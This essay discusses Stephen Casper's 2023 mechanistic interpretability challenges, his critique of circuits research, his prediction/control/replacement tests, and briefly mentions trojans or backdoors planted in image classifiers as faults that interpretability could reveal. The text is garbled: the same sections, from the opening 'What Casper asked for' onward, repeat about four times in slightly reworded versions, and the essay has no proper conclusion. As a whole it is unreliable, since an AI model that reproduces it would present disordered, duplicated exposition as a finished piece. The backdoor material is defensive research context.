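# Casper's "A Challenge for Mechanists" and the trojan-finding competition that followed

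## What Casper asked for in February 2023, and why

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, put two small neural networks online and challenged other researchers to work out the rule behind each one. For each network Casper had invented a labeling function, a rule that assigns every input a 0 or a 1, and had trained the network on the resulting labels. To win, an entrant had to submit the labeling function as a program and show how the network's internal parts produced its outputs. Within about three months Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had recovered the rule for an image network and found a mechanism, though not the rule, for a network that takes pairs of numbers. They described both results in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*. A competition to find trojans in a much larger image classifier came seven months after the February post. The February networks contained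 no trojans, though people often confuse the two contests.

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. A training procedure adjusts its numerical settings, called weights, over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but the file doesn't explain what the weights do, and even a small network has thousands of them.

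Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behavior by working out what its internal parts compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review whose many co-authors include Casper and Heimersheim, adds that this understanding should serve concrete scientific and engineering goals. Casper was making more or less the same argument in 2023.

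A trojan, or backdoor, is a fault that someone plants in a network so that a particular trigger in the input produces a chosen wrong output. For example, a cartoon smiley face pasted into a photograph might make an image classifier name the wrong object, even though it classifies ordinary photographs correctly. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, a retrospective from June 2023, Casper gave trojans as a reason to look inside networks, because someone who can only try inputs and observe outputs during development has almost no chance of finding them.

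### The complaint behind the challenge

The challenge was the seventh of twelve posts in Casper's Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. In the sixth post, which motivated the challenge, Casper criticized a line of research that tries to find "circuits", small groups of neurons and weights that together do an identifiable job. The critique has four premises, some of which could be true even if others are false.

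Casper first accused researchers of cherrypicking, which means choosing a model, task or example because it is easy to explain and then presenting the success as typical. One example was feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly excites a chosen neuron. Casper compared the easily described images on the cover of a well-known 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues with randomly chosen images from a deep layer of another network, which are much harder to describe. The same worry applies to circuits. A large network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks, so a researcher who searches through them without correcting for the number of hypotheses tried will find some tidy ones to report.

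Casper also asked why anyone should check these synthetic images against real photographs that excite the same neuron, when an experiment with human subjects had found the photographs more useful for predicting the neuron's responses. A commenter reasonably answered that two neurons can respond to different aspects of the same photographs, and the synthetic images sometimes show which aspect each neuron responds to. Casper accepted this but still wanted to see the method tested on a task.

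The next premise was that the tasks are toy problems with obvious solutions. Casper's best example concerns a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model completes it with "Mary". The study proposed that the model collects the names, deletes any that occur twice, and outputs the one left over. Casper then wrote a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie are each named twice, so this procedure would produce "Alice", but the model correctly outputs "Charlie".

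This shows that the explained task is narrower than its name, "indirect object identification", and that the model has some further ability the circuit leaves out, though it doesn't refute the explanation for the sentences it was built on. Casper's larger point was that a researcher can guess the mechanism for such a task before examining the network, whereas people use neural networks for the tasks that nobody can program by hand.

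In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan in May 2023, Casper divided mechanistic interpretability into two jobs, coming up with a hypothesis about what the network computes and testing it. He thought the field was making progress on testing. Coming up with hypotheses seemed to him about as hard as getting a computer to write programs from specifications or examples, or to translate between programming languages, and the field had managed because human experts did it on easy problems. Filan objected that a researcher has more information than someone inferring a program from examples, since all the weights are available. Casper agreed that this helps in practice but knew of no proof that it makes the problem tractable.

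In the sixth post, Casper had argued that automating hypothesis generation was the only mechanistic work the AI safety community should prioritize. A commenter thought this was too strict, and that human insight is fine as long as the amount stays constant or grows very slowly with the size of the network, for example logarithmically. The commenter's standard seems right to me, but Casper's complaint still holds because the work published at the time didn't meet that weaker standard either.

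## What Casper asked for in February 2023, and why

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, put two small neural networks online and challenged other researchers to work out the labeling function behind each one. A labeling function is a rule that assigns every input a 0 or a 1. Casper had invented one for each network, kept it secret, and trained the network on the resulting labels. To win, an entrant had to submit the labeling function as a program and show how the network's internal parts produced its outputs. Within about three months Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, had recovered the rule for one network, which takes images, and had found a mechanism, but not the rule, for the other, which takes pairs of numbers. A competition to find trojans in a much larger image classifier came seven months after the February post.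 The February challenges involved no trojans, though people often confuse them with that competition.

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but the weights come without explanation, and even a small network can have thousands.

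Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behavior by working out what its internal parts compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review that Casper co-authored with many others, adds that this understanding should serve concrete scientific and engineering goals. Casper was arguing for more or less the same thing in 2023.

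A trojan, or backdoor, is a fault that someone plants in a network so that a particular trigger in the input produces a chosen wrong output. For example, a cartoon smiley face pasted into a photograph might make an image classifier name the wrong object, even though it classifies ordinary photographs correctly. In the June 2023 retrospective *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper gave trojans as a reason to look inside networks, because someone who can only supply inputs and observe outputs during development has almost no chance of finding them.

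### The complaint behind the challenge

The challenge was the seventh of twelve posts in Casper's Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. It was motivated by the sixth post (EIS VI), in which Casper criticized research into "circuits", small groups of neurons and weights that together do an identifiable job. His critique has four premises, and some could be false even if the others are true.

Casper began with cherrypicking, in which researchers choose a model, task or example because it is easy to explain, then present the success as typical. One example was feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Casper compared the easily described pictures on the cover of a well-known 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues with random pictures from a deep layer of another network, which are much harder to interpret. Circuits raise the same worry. A large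 network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks, so researchers who search through them without correcting for the number of hypotheses they tried will find something tidy to report.

Casper also questioned the need for the synthetic images, since Olah and colleagues checked them against real images that excite the same neuron, and a later experiment had found the real images more useful to people predicting a neuron's responses. A commenter reasonably replied that neurons can respond to similar photographs for different reasons, and the synthetic images sometimes reveal which aspect of a photograph matters. Casper accepted this, but still wanted to see the method tested on a task.

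The next premise was that the tasks are toy problems with obvious solutions. Casper's best example concerns a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model supplies "Mary". Wang and colleagues explained this in three steps: the model collects the names, deletes any that occur twice, and outputs the one left over. Casper then wrote an example in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the three steps yield "Alice", but the model correctly answers "Charlie".

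This shows that the task Wang and colleagues explained is narrower than its name, "indirect object identification", and that the model has some further ability that the circuit leaves out. It doesn't refute their explanation for the sentences they studied. Casper's larger point was that a researcher can guess the mechanism for such a task before looking inside the network, whereas people use neural networks for tasks where nobody can write the program by hand.

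Casper was also concerned about the field's reliance on human labor. In a May 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, he split mechanistic interpretability into two jobs: coming up with a hypothesis about what the network computes, and testing it. He thought testing was making progress, but coming up with hypotheses looked about as hard as getting a computer to write programs from examples or translate between programming languages. The field had managed so far because human experts came up with the hypotheses themselves, on easy problems. Filan objected that researchers have more than a few examples to work from, since they have all the weights. Casper agreed that this helps in practice but knew of no theoretical way around the difficulty.

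In the sixth post Casper had gone further, arguing that automated hypothesis generation was the only mechanistic work the AI safety community should prioritize. A commenter thought that set the bar slightly too high, and that human insight is fine as long as the amount needed grows very slowly with the size of the network (staying constant, say, or growing logarithmically). That is probably a better target, but it doesn't answer Casper's complaint that large amounts of expert effort were going into very small networks.

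Last, Casper argued that this work had produced no tools good enough for engineers to prefer them on real problems. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to skeptics of interpretability in general with two examples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of attributing a network's decisions to build a leading image classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, components that continue a pattern by looking up its earlier occurrence, led to better designs for another type of language model. The 2013 example predates the circuits work, so it hardly bears on Casper's charge. The discovery of induction heads is relevant, but it helped people build stronger models, and Casper mainly wanted tools that find faults.

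Casper accepted exploratory research, and praised two of the criticized studies, on curve detection and on modular addition, as thorough enough to leave little room for plausible doubt. But Casper thought exploratory work should not take up most of the effort, and that researchers should label it honestly and be able to give some account of how it leads to a practical method. Casper also told Filan that applied work gives a clearer signal of whether a field is making progress, which matters more if powerful AI arrives soon.

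### Three tests of usefulness

If intuition is a poor way to judge explanations, researchers need another test. Casper illustrated this with an imaginary neuron that seems to detect dogs. If a synthetic image made to activate the neuron looks like a dog, that is only a hypothesis about what the neuron does. Finding that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things is still weak evidence. But if a researcher removes the neuron (an ablation) and the network loses only its ability to recognize dogs, the researcher has used the interpretation to make a specific change to the network's behavior.

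Casper proposed three kinds of useful thing that an interpretation might let people do:

- **Prediction:** say in advance how the network will handle interesting new inputs, for example by discovering the trigger of a trojan.
- **Control:** change what the network does by editing its parameters, for example by removing a trojan cleanly.
- **Replacement:** discard the network and use a simpler, reverse-engineered program in its place.

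The February challenges belong under replacement, and the trojan competition under prediction. Neither tests control.

Casper's challenges fit replacement less closely than they seem to. Casper described benchmarks of this type as reconstructing the function that someone used "to design or supervise" a network, but designing a network differs from supervising it. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds a network directly from a known program, so the network does contain that program. Casper's labeling functions only supervised the training. The network could have learned some other way to produce the same labels, so an entrant might explain it perfectly without recovering the labeling function.

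### Two networks and their secret rules

For the image challenge, Casper took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and used his own rule to label about half of the images 1 and the rest 0. He then trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every part of an image, to predict these labels instead of the digits. After training on 50,000 images, the network reached 95.58% accuracy on images it had not seen.

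The other network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network behind today's chatbots. It took two whole numbers and returned a 0 or a 1. The February post gave the range of those numbers as 0 to 113, but in the code Casper later published it is 0 to 112, which makes 12,769 possible pairs. Casper trained the network on half of the pairs, and it classified 97.27% of the other half correctly, making about 175 mistakes.

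Casper gave hints for both challenges. Entrants in the image challenge learned that one sentence was enough to state the rule, and they got a picture that "may be helpful". The picture helped a lot because the rule depended on it, and one person found the labeling function just by playing with the model, without mechanistic interpretability. Casper later regretted the hint. For the transformer, Casper published a map of the correct labels next to a map of the network's outputs, and pointed out that the mistakes cluster near the curved parts of the boundary between 0s and 1s. One reader wondered what was left to find if the correct labels were already public, but entrants still had to find the program that generates them.

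The first person to solve each challenge would direct $750 to a high-impact charity, for a total of $1,500. Casper would give $500 of each prize, and the other $250 would come from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose code Casper had adapted for the transformer. Entrants could use any interpretability tool. They could also find the labeling function by other means and then use it to look for the mechanism, but a winning entry had to include a mechanistic explanation with enough evidence to support it. Casper would make the final decision, possibly with Nanda.

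The imperfect accuracy was deliberate. Nanda and colleagues had studied a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock) and had found a neat algorithm inside it. Casper thought real networks rarely learn such elegant algorithms. A reader might object that nobody can extract a function from a network that never quite learned it. Casper's response was that this is "kind of the point", because engineers have to work with networks like that.

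### What a failure would have shown

Casper argued that an approach that can't solve problems like these may not be very promising for the most difficult work in AI safety. He reasoned that a powerful system in a high-stakes setting would almost certainly be harder to understand than either of these networks, so the challenges set a minimum standard.

This argument depends on difficulty rising with size, and there is direct evidence against that. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to understand tiny MNIST classifiers, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons each. The researchers used dictionary learning, which breaks a network's activity into a larger set of components, with only a few active at a time. They expected this to be easier than working on language models, but it was harder than they had expected, and they eventually moved on to language models, where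 the method produced their main published results. One possible explanation they gave was that small models are "just pathological in some way" and lack crisp abstractions. A team that applied Casper's conditional strictly would have dropped dictionary learning too early.

I would not push this too far, though.

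## What Casper asked for in February 2023, and why

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, put two small neural networks online and challenged other researchers to work out the labeling function behind each one, the secret rule he had used to label every input 0 or 1 for training. To win, an entrant had to submit the labeling function as a program and show how the network's internal parts produced its answers. Within about three months Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, had recovered the rule for the image network and found a mechanism, though not the rule, for the other network, which takes pairs of numbers. A competition to find trojans in a much larger image classifier came seven months after the February post. The February challenges involved no trojans, though people often confuse the two events.

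A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts its numerical settings, called weights, over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but they come with no explanation, and even a small network can have thousands.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behavior by working out what its internal parts compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review that Casper co-authored with many others, adds that this understanding should serve concrete scientific and engineering goals. Casper was arguing for more or less the same thing in 2023.

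A trojan, or backdoor, is a fault that someone plants in a network so that a particular trigger in the input produces a chosen wrong output. For example, a cartoon smiley face pasted into a photograph might make an image classifier name the wrong object, even though it classifies ordinary photographs correctly. In the June 2023 retrospective *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper gave such faults as a reason to look inside networks, because someone who can only feed in inputs and read outputs during development has almost no chance of finding them.

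### The complaint behind the challenge

The challenge was the seventh of twelve posts in Casper's Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. Its motive came from the sixth post, where Casper criticized a line of research that looks for "circuits", small groups of neurons and weights that together do an identifiable job. His critique has four premises, and some could be false even if others are true.

Casper began with cherrypicking, in which researchers choose a model, task or example because it is easy to explain, then present the success as typical. One example was feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly excites a chosen neuron. Casper compared the easily described pictures on the cover of a well-known 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues with random pictures from a deep layer of another network, which are much less clear. Circuits raise the same worry because a large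 network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks. Researchers who search through them without correcting for the number of hypotheses they tried will find one that seems easy to explain.

Casper also asked why anyone needed the synthetic images, since Olah and colleagues checked them against real images that excite the same neuron, and people in a later experiment predicted a neuron's responses better with the real images. A commenter reasonably answered that neurons can respond to similar photographs for different reasons, and that the synthetic images sometimes reveal which aspect of the photograph matters. Casper accepted this, but still wanted to see the method tested on a task.

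Casper's next premise was that the tasks are toys with obvious solutions. Casper's best example is a 2022 study of GPT-2 small, an early language model, by Wang and colleagues. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model completes it with "Mary". Wang and colleagues explain this in three steps: collect the names, delete any that occur twice, and output the one left over. Casper wrote a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the three steps yield "Alice", but the model correctly answers "Charlie".

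This shows that the task Wang and colleagues explained is narrower than its name, "indirect object identification", and that the model has some further ability the circuit leaves out. It doesn't refute their explanation for the sentences they studied. Casper's larger point was that a researcher can guess the mechanism for such a task before examining the network, whereas people use neural networks for tasks that nobody can program by hand.

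Another reason was the field's reliance on human labor. In a May 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Casper split mechanistic interpretability into forming a hypothesis about what the network computes and testing it. He thought researchers were making progress on testing. Forming hypotheses looked to him about as hard as getting a computer to write programs from examples or translate between programming languages, and the field had managed because human experts did it on easy problems. Filan objected that researchers have access to all the weights, not just examples. Casper agreed that this helps in practice but knew of no theoretical way around the difficulty.

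In the sixth post, Casper had gone further, arguing that automated hypothesis generation was the only mechanistic work the AI safety community should prioritize. A commenter thought this set the bar slightly too high, and that human insight is fine as long as the amount needed stays constant or grows very slowly with the size of the network, such as logarithmically. That is probably a better target, but it doesn't resolve Casper's complaint that experts were putting a lot of effort into very small problems.

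Last, Casper argued that all this work had produced no tools that engineers would prefer for real problems. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies on behalf of interpretability in general. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus found a leading image classifier by using a new method for attributing a network's decisions. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, components that continue a pattern by looking up its earlier occurrence, led to better designs for another type of model. The 2013 case predates the circuits work, so it hardly bears on Casper's charge. The discovery of induction heads is more relevant, but it helped people build stronger models, and Casper mainly wanted tools that find faults.

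Casper accepted exploratory research but argued that it should not take up most of the effort, and that researchers should label it honestly and be able to give some account of how it leads to a practical method. Casper praised two of the criticized studies, on curve detection and on modular addition, as thorough enough to leave little room for plausible doubt. Applied work, Casper told Filan, gives a clearer signal of whether a field is making progress.

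### Prediction, control, replacement

If intuition is a poor judge of explanations, they need another test. Casper gave the example of an imaginary neuron that seems to detect dogs. A synthetic image that looks like a dog only suggests a hypothesis, and finding that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things is still weak evidence. But if a researcher removes the neuron (an ablation) and the network can no longer recognize dogs, while doing everything else as well as before, the researcher has used the interpretation to make a specific change in the network's behavior.

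Casper proposed three tests of whether an interpretation is useful in this way. The first is whether people can use it to predict how the network will handle interesting new inputs, for example by discovering the trigger of a trojan. The second is whether they can use it to control what the network does by editing its parameters, perhaps to remove a trojan cleanly. The third is whether they can replace the network with a simpler, reverse-engineered program. The February challenges tested replacement and the trojan competition tested prediction, but neither tested control.

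Casper's challenge fits the replacement type of benchmark less closely than it seems to. He described such benchmarks as reconstructing the function that someone used "to design or supervise" a network, but designing a network differs from supervising it. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds a network directly from a known program, so the network contains that program. Casper's labeling functions only supervised the training, and the network could have learned to produce the same labels some other way. An entrant might therefore explain the network perfectly without recovering the labeling function.

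### Two networks and their secret rules

For the image challenge, Casper used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across every part of an image. Casper's rule labeled about half of the images 1 and the rest 0, and the network was trained on 50,000 of them to predict these labels rather than identify the digits. It reached 95.58% accuracy on the test images.

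The other network was a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the type of network behind today's chatbots. It took two whole numbers and returned a 0 or a 1. The February post gave the range of the inputs as 0 to 113, but the code Casper later published implies 0 to 112, which makes 12,769 possible pairs. Casper trained the network on half of them. It classified 97.27% of the other half correctly, making roughly 175 mistakes.

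Casper gave hints for both challenges. For the image challenge, Casper told entrants that the rule could be stated in one sentence and gave them a picture that "may be helpful". The picture helped a lot because the rule depended on it, and one person found the labeling function just by playing with the model, without any mechanistic interpretability. Casper later regretted the hint. For the transformer, Casper published a map of the correct labels next to a map of the network's answers, and pointed out that the mistakes cluster near the curved parts of the boundary between 0s and 1s. One reader asked why the network was needed if the correct labels were already public. Casper replied that the goal was to use interpretability tools to find the program that explains the labels.

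The first person to solve either challenge would earn $750 for a high-impact charity, for a total of $1,500 across the two. Casper would give $500 of each prize, and the other $250 would come from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose code Casper had adapted for the transformer. Entrants could use any interpretability tool they liked. They could also find the labeling function by other means and then use it to look for the mechanism, but a winning entry had to include a mechanistic explanation with enough evidence. Casper would make the final decision, possibly with Nanda.

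The imperfect accuracy was deliberate. Nanda and colleagues had studied a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock) and found a neat algorithm inside. Casper thought real networks rarely learn anything so elegant. A reader might object that nobody can extract a function from a network that never quite learned it, but Casper said this was "kind of the point" because engineers have to work with such networks.

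### What a failure would have shown

Casper argued that an approach that can't solve problems of this type may not be very promising for the hardest work in AI safety. He reasoned that a highly intelligent system in a high-stakes setting will probably be much harder to understand than either of these networks, so the challenges set a minimum standard.

This assumes that small networks are the easy case, but there is some direct evidence against that. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to understand tiny MNIST classifiers, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons each, using dictionary learning. This method breaks a network's activity into components, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers expected the classifiers to be easier than language models, but the problem was harder than they thought. They eventually switched to language models, where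 the method led to a published paper. One possible explanation they gave was that small models are "just pathological in some way" and lack crisp abstractions. A team that applied Casper's conditional strictly might have dropped dictionary learning after the work on small classifiers.

The example comes from an informal lab note, and the researchers found only a set of interpretable components in language models, much less than the complete program Casper was asking for. It shows that a method can struggle on a small network and still be worth pursuing on a large one, but not that anyone can fully reverse-engineer the large one. Casper had already asked readers of the challenge whether larger systems might turn out easier to interpret.

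A failure would also have been hard to interpret. An entrant who failed to find the labeling function might have used a weak method, or the network might never have contained that function. Skill also matters. Several people who tried the challenges told Casper they were stuck, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then solved them.

Casper's conditional does not imply the converse, that a method which succeeds here is promising for harder systems, because the challenge sets only a minimum. Success on a task that somebody else chose answers the charge of cherrypicking, at least for two networks. It does not address the other three premises, since the tasks were still toys, human experts still did the work, and no engineer gained a new tool. In the retrospective, Casper called both challenges "completely toy" and added that future ones should not be.

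A commenter there objected to that last remark. The commenter argued that toy problems are open to more people, take less effort to iterate on, and isolate one part of a difficulty so that researchers can make progress in a single step. The commenter added that they suit new methods that don't yet work well enough to justify serious resources, and that the field can discard whatever fails to scale. Casper replied by citing the sixth post, which gives toy problems as part of the reason the field has been relatively unproductive. That doesn't really answer the objection, because the commenter had already granted that toy problems shouldn't be the only kind.

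Casper had given a better answer in an earlier exchange, when a commenter noted that toy problems in science have often led to theories that solve real ones. Casper agreed, but replied that problems humans can guess the solution to may differ in kind from problems nobody can, so practice on the first kind may never lead to progress on the second. Casper also argued that if toy work is a stage on the way to useful tools, those tools should start to appear at some point, and saw no clear trend toward them after about six years of circuits research.

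## What Casper asked for in February 2023, and why

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, put two small neural networks online and challenged other researchers to work out the secret rule behind each one. Casper had invented each rule, a labeling function that assigns every input a 0 or a 1, and had trained the network on the resulting labels. To win, an entrant had to provide the labeling function as a program and show how the network's internal parts produced their outputs. Within about three months Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, had recovered the rule for the image network and had found a mechanism, though not the rule, for the network that takes pairs of numbers. The February challenges involved no trojans, though people often confuse them with a competition seven months later to find trojans in a much larger image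 classifier.

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that a training procedure adjusts over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but the file has no notes on what they do, and even a small network can have thousands of them.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behavior by working out what its internal parts compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with Casper among its many co-authors, adds that this understanding should serve concrete scientific and engineering goals. Casper was arguing for more or less the same thing in 2023.

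A trojan, or backdoor, is a fault that someone plants in a network so that a particular trigger in the input produces a chosen wrong output. For example, an image classifier might handle ordinary photographs correctly but name the wrong object when a cartoon smiley face is pasted into one. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, a retrospective from June 2023, Casper argued that such faults are a reason to look inside networks, because someone who can only supply inputs and observe outputs during development has almost no chance of finding them.

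### The complaint behind the challenge

The challenge was the seventh of twelve posts in Casper's Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. Its motive came from the sixth post, where Casper criticized research that looks for "circuits", small groups of neurons and weights that together do an identifiable job. The critique has four premises, and some could be true even if others are false.

Casper began with cherrypicking, in which researchers choose a model, task or example because it is easy to explain, then present the success as typical. One example was feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly excites a chosen neuron. The pictures on the cover of a well-known 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues are easy to describe. Casper set them beside random pictures from a deep layer of another network, which are much harder to make out. Circuits raise the same worry, because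 a large network contains so many possible subnetworks that researchers who search through them without correcting for the number of hypotheses they tried will find a result that looks tidy.

Casper also asked why anyone needed the synthetic images, since Olah and colleagues checked them against real images that excite the same neuron, and people in a later experiment had predicted a neuron's responses better with the real images. A commenter replied that neurons can respond to similar photographs for different reasons, and that the synthetic images sometimes show which aspect of the photograph matters. Casper accepted this but still wanted to see the method tested on a task.

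The next premise was that the tasks are toys with obvious solutions. Casper's best example concerns a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model names Mary as the recipient. Wang and colleagues' explanation has three steps: collect the names, delete any that occur twice, and output the one left over. Casper then wrote a counterexample in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the three steps yield "Alice", but the model correctly answers "Charlie".

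This shows that the task Wang and colleagues explained is narrower than its name, "indirect object identification", and that the model has some further ability that the circuit leaves out. It doesn't refute their explanation for the sentences they studied. Casper's larger point was that a researcher can guess the mechanism for such a task before examining the network, whereas people use neural networks for tasks where nobody can write the program by hand.

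Casper was also concerned about the field's reliance on human labor. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan in May 2023, he split mechanistic interpretability into coming up with a hypothesis about what the network computes and testing that hypothesis. He said researchers were making progress on testing. But coming up with hypotheses looked to him about as hard as getting a computer to write programs from examples or translate between programming languages, and the field had managed so far because human experts did it themselves on easy problems. Filan objected that researchers have all the network's weights, not just examples. Casper agreed that this helps in practice but knew of no theoretical way around the difficulty.

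In the sixth post, Casper had gone further, arguing that automated hypothesis generation was the only mechanistic work the AI safety community should prioritize. A commenter thought this set the bar slightly too high, and that human insight is fine as long as the amount of it grows very slowly with the size of the network (for example, if it stays constant or grows logarithmically). That is probably a better target, but it doesn't answer Casper's complaint that experts were putting large amounts of effort into very small problems.

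Last, Casper argued that all this work had produced no tools good enough for engineers to prefer them on real problems. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies with two examples from interpretability in general. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus found a leading image classifier by using a new method for attributing a network's decisions. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, components that continue a pattern by looking up its earlier occurrence, led to better designs for another type of model. The 2013 example predates the circuits work, so it is hardly relevant to Casper's criticism. The induction heads example is relevant, but the discovery helped people build stronger models, while Casper mainly wanted tools that find faults.

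Casper thought exploratory research had a place but should not take up most of the effort. Casper wanted researchers to label it honestly and be able to give some account of how it leads to a practical method. Casper praised two of the criticized studies, one on curve detection and one on modular addition, as thorough enough to leave little room for plausible doubt. Casper also told Filan that applied work gives a clearer signal of whether a field is making progress.

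### Prediction, control, replacement

If intuition is a poor way to judge an explanation, researchers need another test. Casper gave the example of an imaginary neuron that seems to detect dogs. If a synthetic image made to activate the neuron looks like a dog, that only suggests a hypothesis. Finding that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things is still weak evidence. But if a researcher removes the neuron (an ablation) and the network can no longer recognize dogs while doing everything else as well as before, the researcher has used the interpretation to remove a specific ability.

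Casper proposed three tests of whether an interpretation is useful in this way. The first is prediction, which means saying in advance how the network will handle interesting new inputs, for example by finding a trojan's trigger. The second is control, which means changing the network's behavior by editing its parameters, perhaps to remove a trojan cleanly. The third is replacement, which means discarding the network and using a simpler, reverse-engineered program instead. The February challenges belong under replacement and the trojan competition under prediction, so neither tests control.

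Casper's challenges fit replacement less closely than they seem to. Casper described benchmarks of this type as reconstructing the function used "to design or supervise" a network, but the two differ. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds a network directly from a known program, so the network implements that program. Casper's labeling functions only supervised the training, so the network could reach the right answers some other way. An entrant might explain the network perfectly and still not find the labeling function.

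### Two networks and their secret rules

For the image challenge, Casper used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every part of an image. Casper used a rule to label about half of the images 1 and the rest 0, and the network learned to predict these labels instead of the digits. It trained on 50,000 images and reached 95.58% accuracy on the test images.

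The other network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind today's chatbots. It took two whole numbers and returned a 0 or a 1. The February post gave the range for each number as 0 to 113, but the code Casper later published implies 0 to 112, which makes 12,769 possible pairs. Casper trained the network on half of the pairs. It got 97.27% of the other half right, making roughly 175 mistakes.

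Casper gave hints for both challenges. He told entrants in the image challenge that the rule could be stated in one sentence, and gave them a picture that "may be helpful". The picture helped a lot because the rule depended on it, and one person found the labeling function by playing with the model, without using mechanistic interpretability. Casper later regretted the hint. For the transformer, he published a map of the correct labels next to a map of the network's answers, and pointed out that the mistakes cluster near the curved parts of the boundary between 0s and 1s. One reader asked why the network was needed if the correct labels were already public. Casper replied that the goal was to use interpretability tools to find the program that explains the labels.

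The first person to solve each of the two challenges would earn $750 for a high-impact charity, with $500 from Casper and $250 from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose code Casper had adapted for the transformer. Entrants could use any interpretability tool. They could also find the labeling function by other means and then use it to look for the mechanism, but a winning entry had to include a mechanistic explanation with enough evidence. Casper would make the final decision, possibly with Nanda.

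The imperfect accuracy was deliberate. Nanda and colleagues had studied a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock) and found a neat algorithm inside. Casper thought real networks rarely learn anything so elegant. A reader might object that nobody can extract a function from a network that never quite learned it. Casper's response was that this is "kind of the point", because engineers have to work with networks like that.

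### What a failure would have shown

Casper argued that an approach that can't solve problems of this type may not be very promising for the difficult work in AI safety. He saw the challenges as a minimum test, because a highly intelligent system in a high-stakes setting will probably be much harder to understand than either of these networks.

This assumes that small networks are the easy case, but there is some direct evidence against that. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to understand tiny MNIST classifiers, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons each. The researchers used dictionary learning, which breaks a network's activity down into components, only a few of them active at a time. They expected these classifiers to be easier than language models, but the problem proved harder than they thought. They eventually switched to language models, where the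 method led to a published paper. One possible explanation they gave was that small models are "just pathological in some way" and lack crisp abstractions. A team that applied Casper's conditional strictly might have dropped dictionary learning instead of switching to language models.

The example is limited because it comes from an informal lab note, and the researchers found only a set of interpretable components in language models, much less than the complete program Casper was asking for. A method that struggles on a small network can still be worth pursuing on a large one, but finding interpretable components in the large network doesn't amount to reverse-engineering it. Casper himself asked readers of the challenge whether larger systems might be easier to interpret.

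A failure would also have been hard to interpret. An entrant who didn't find the labeling function might have had a weak method, or might have been looking for something the network never contained. Skill matters too. Several people who tried the challenges told Casper they were stuck, while Heimersheim and Hobbhahn succeeded.

The converse claim, that a method which succeeds here is promising for harder systems, does not follow from Casper's conditional. Success on a task that somebody else chose answers the charge of cherrypicking, at least for two networks. It does not address the other three premises, since the tasks were still toys, human experts still did the work, and no engineer gained a new tool. In the retrospective, Casper called both challenges "completely toy" and said that future ones should not be.

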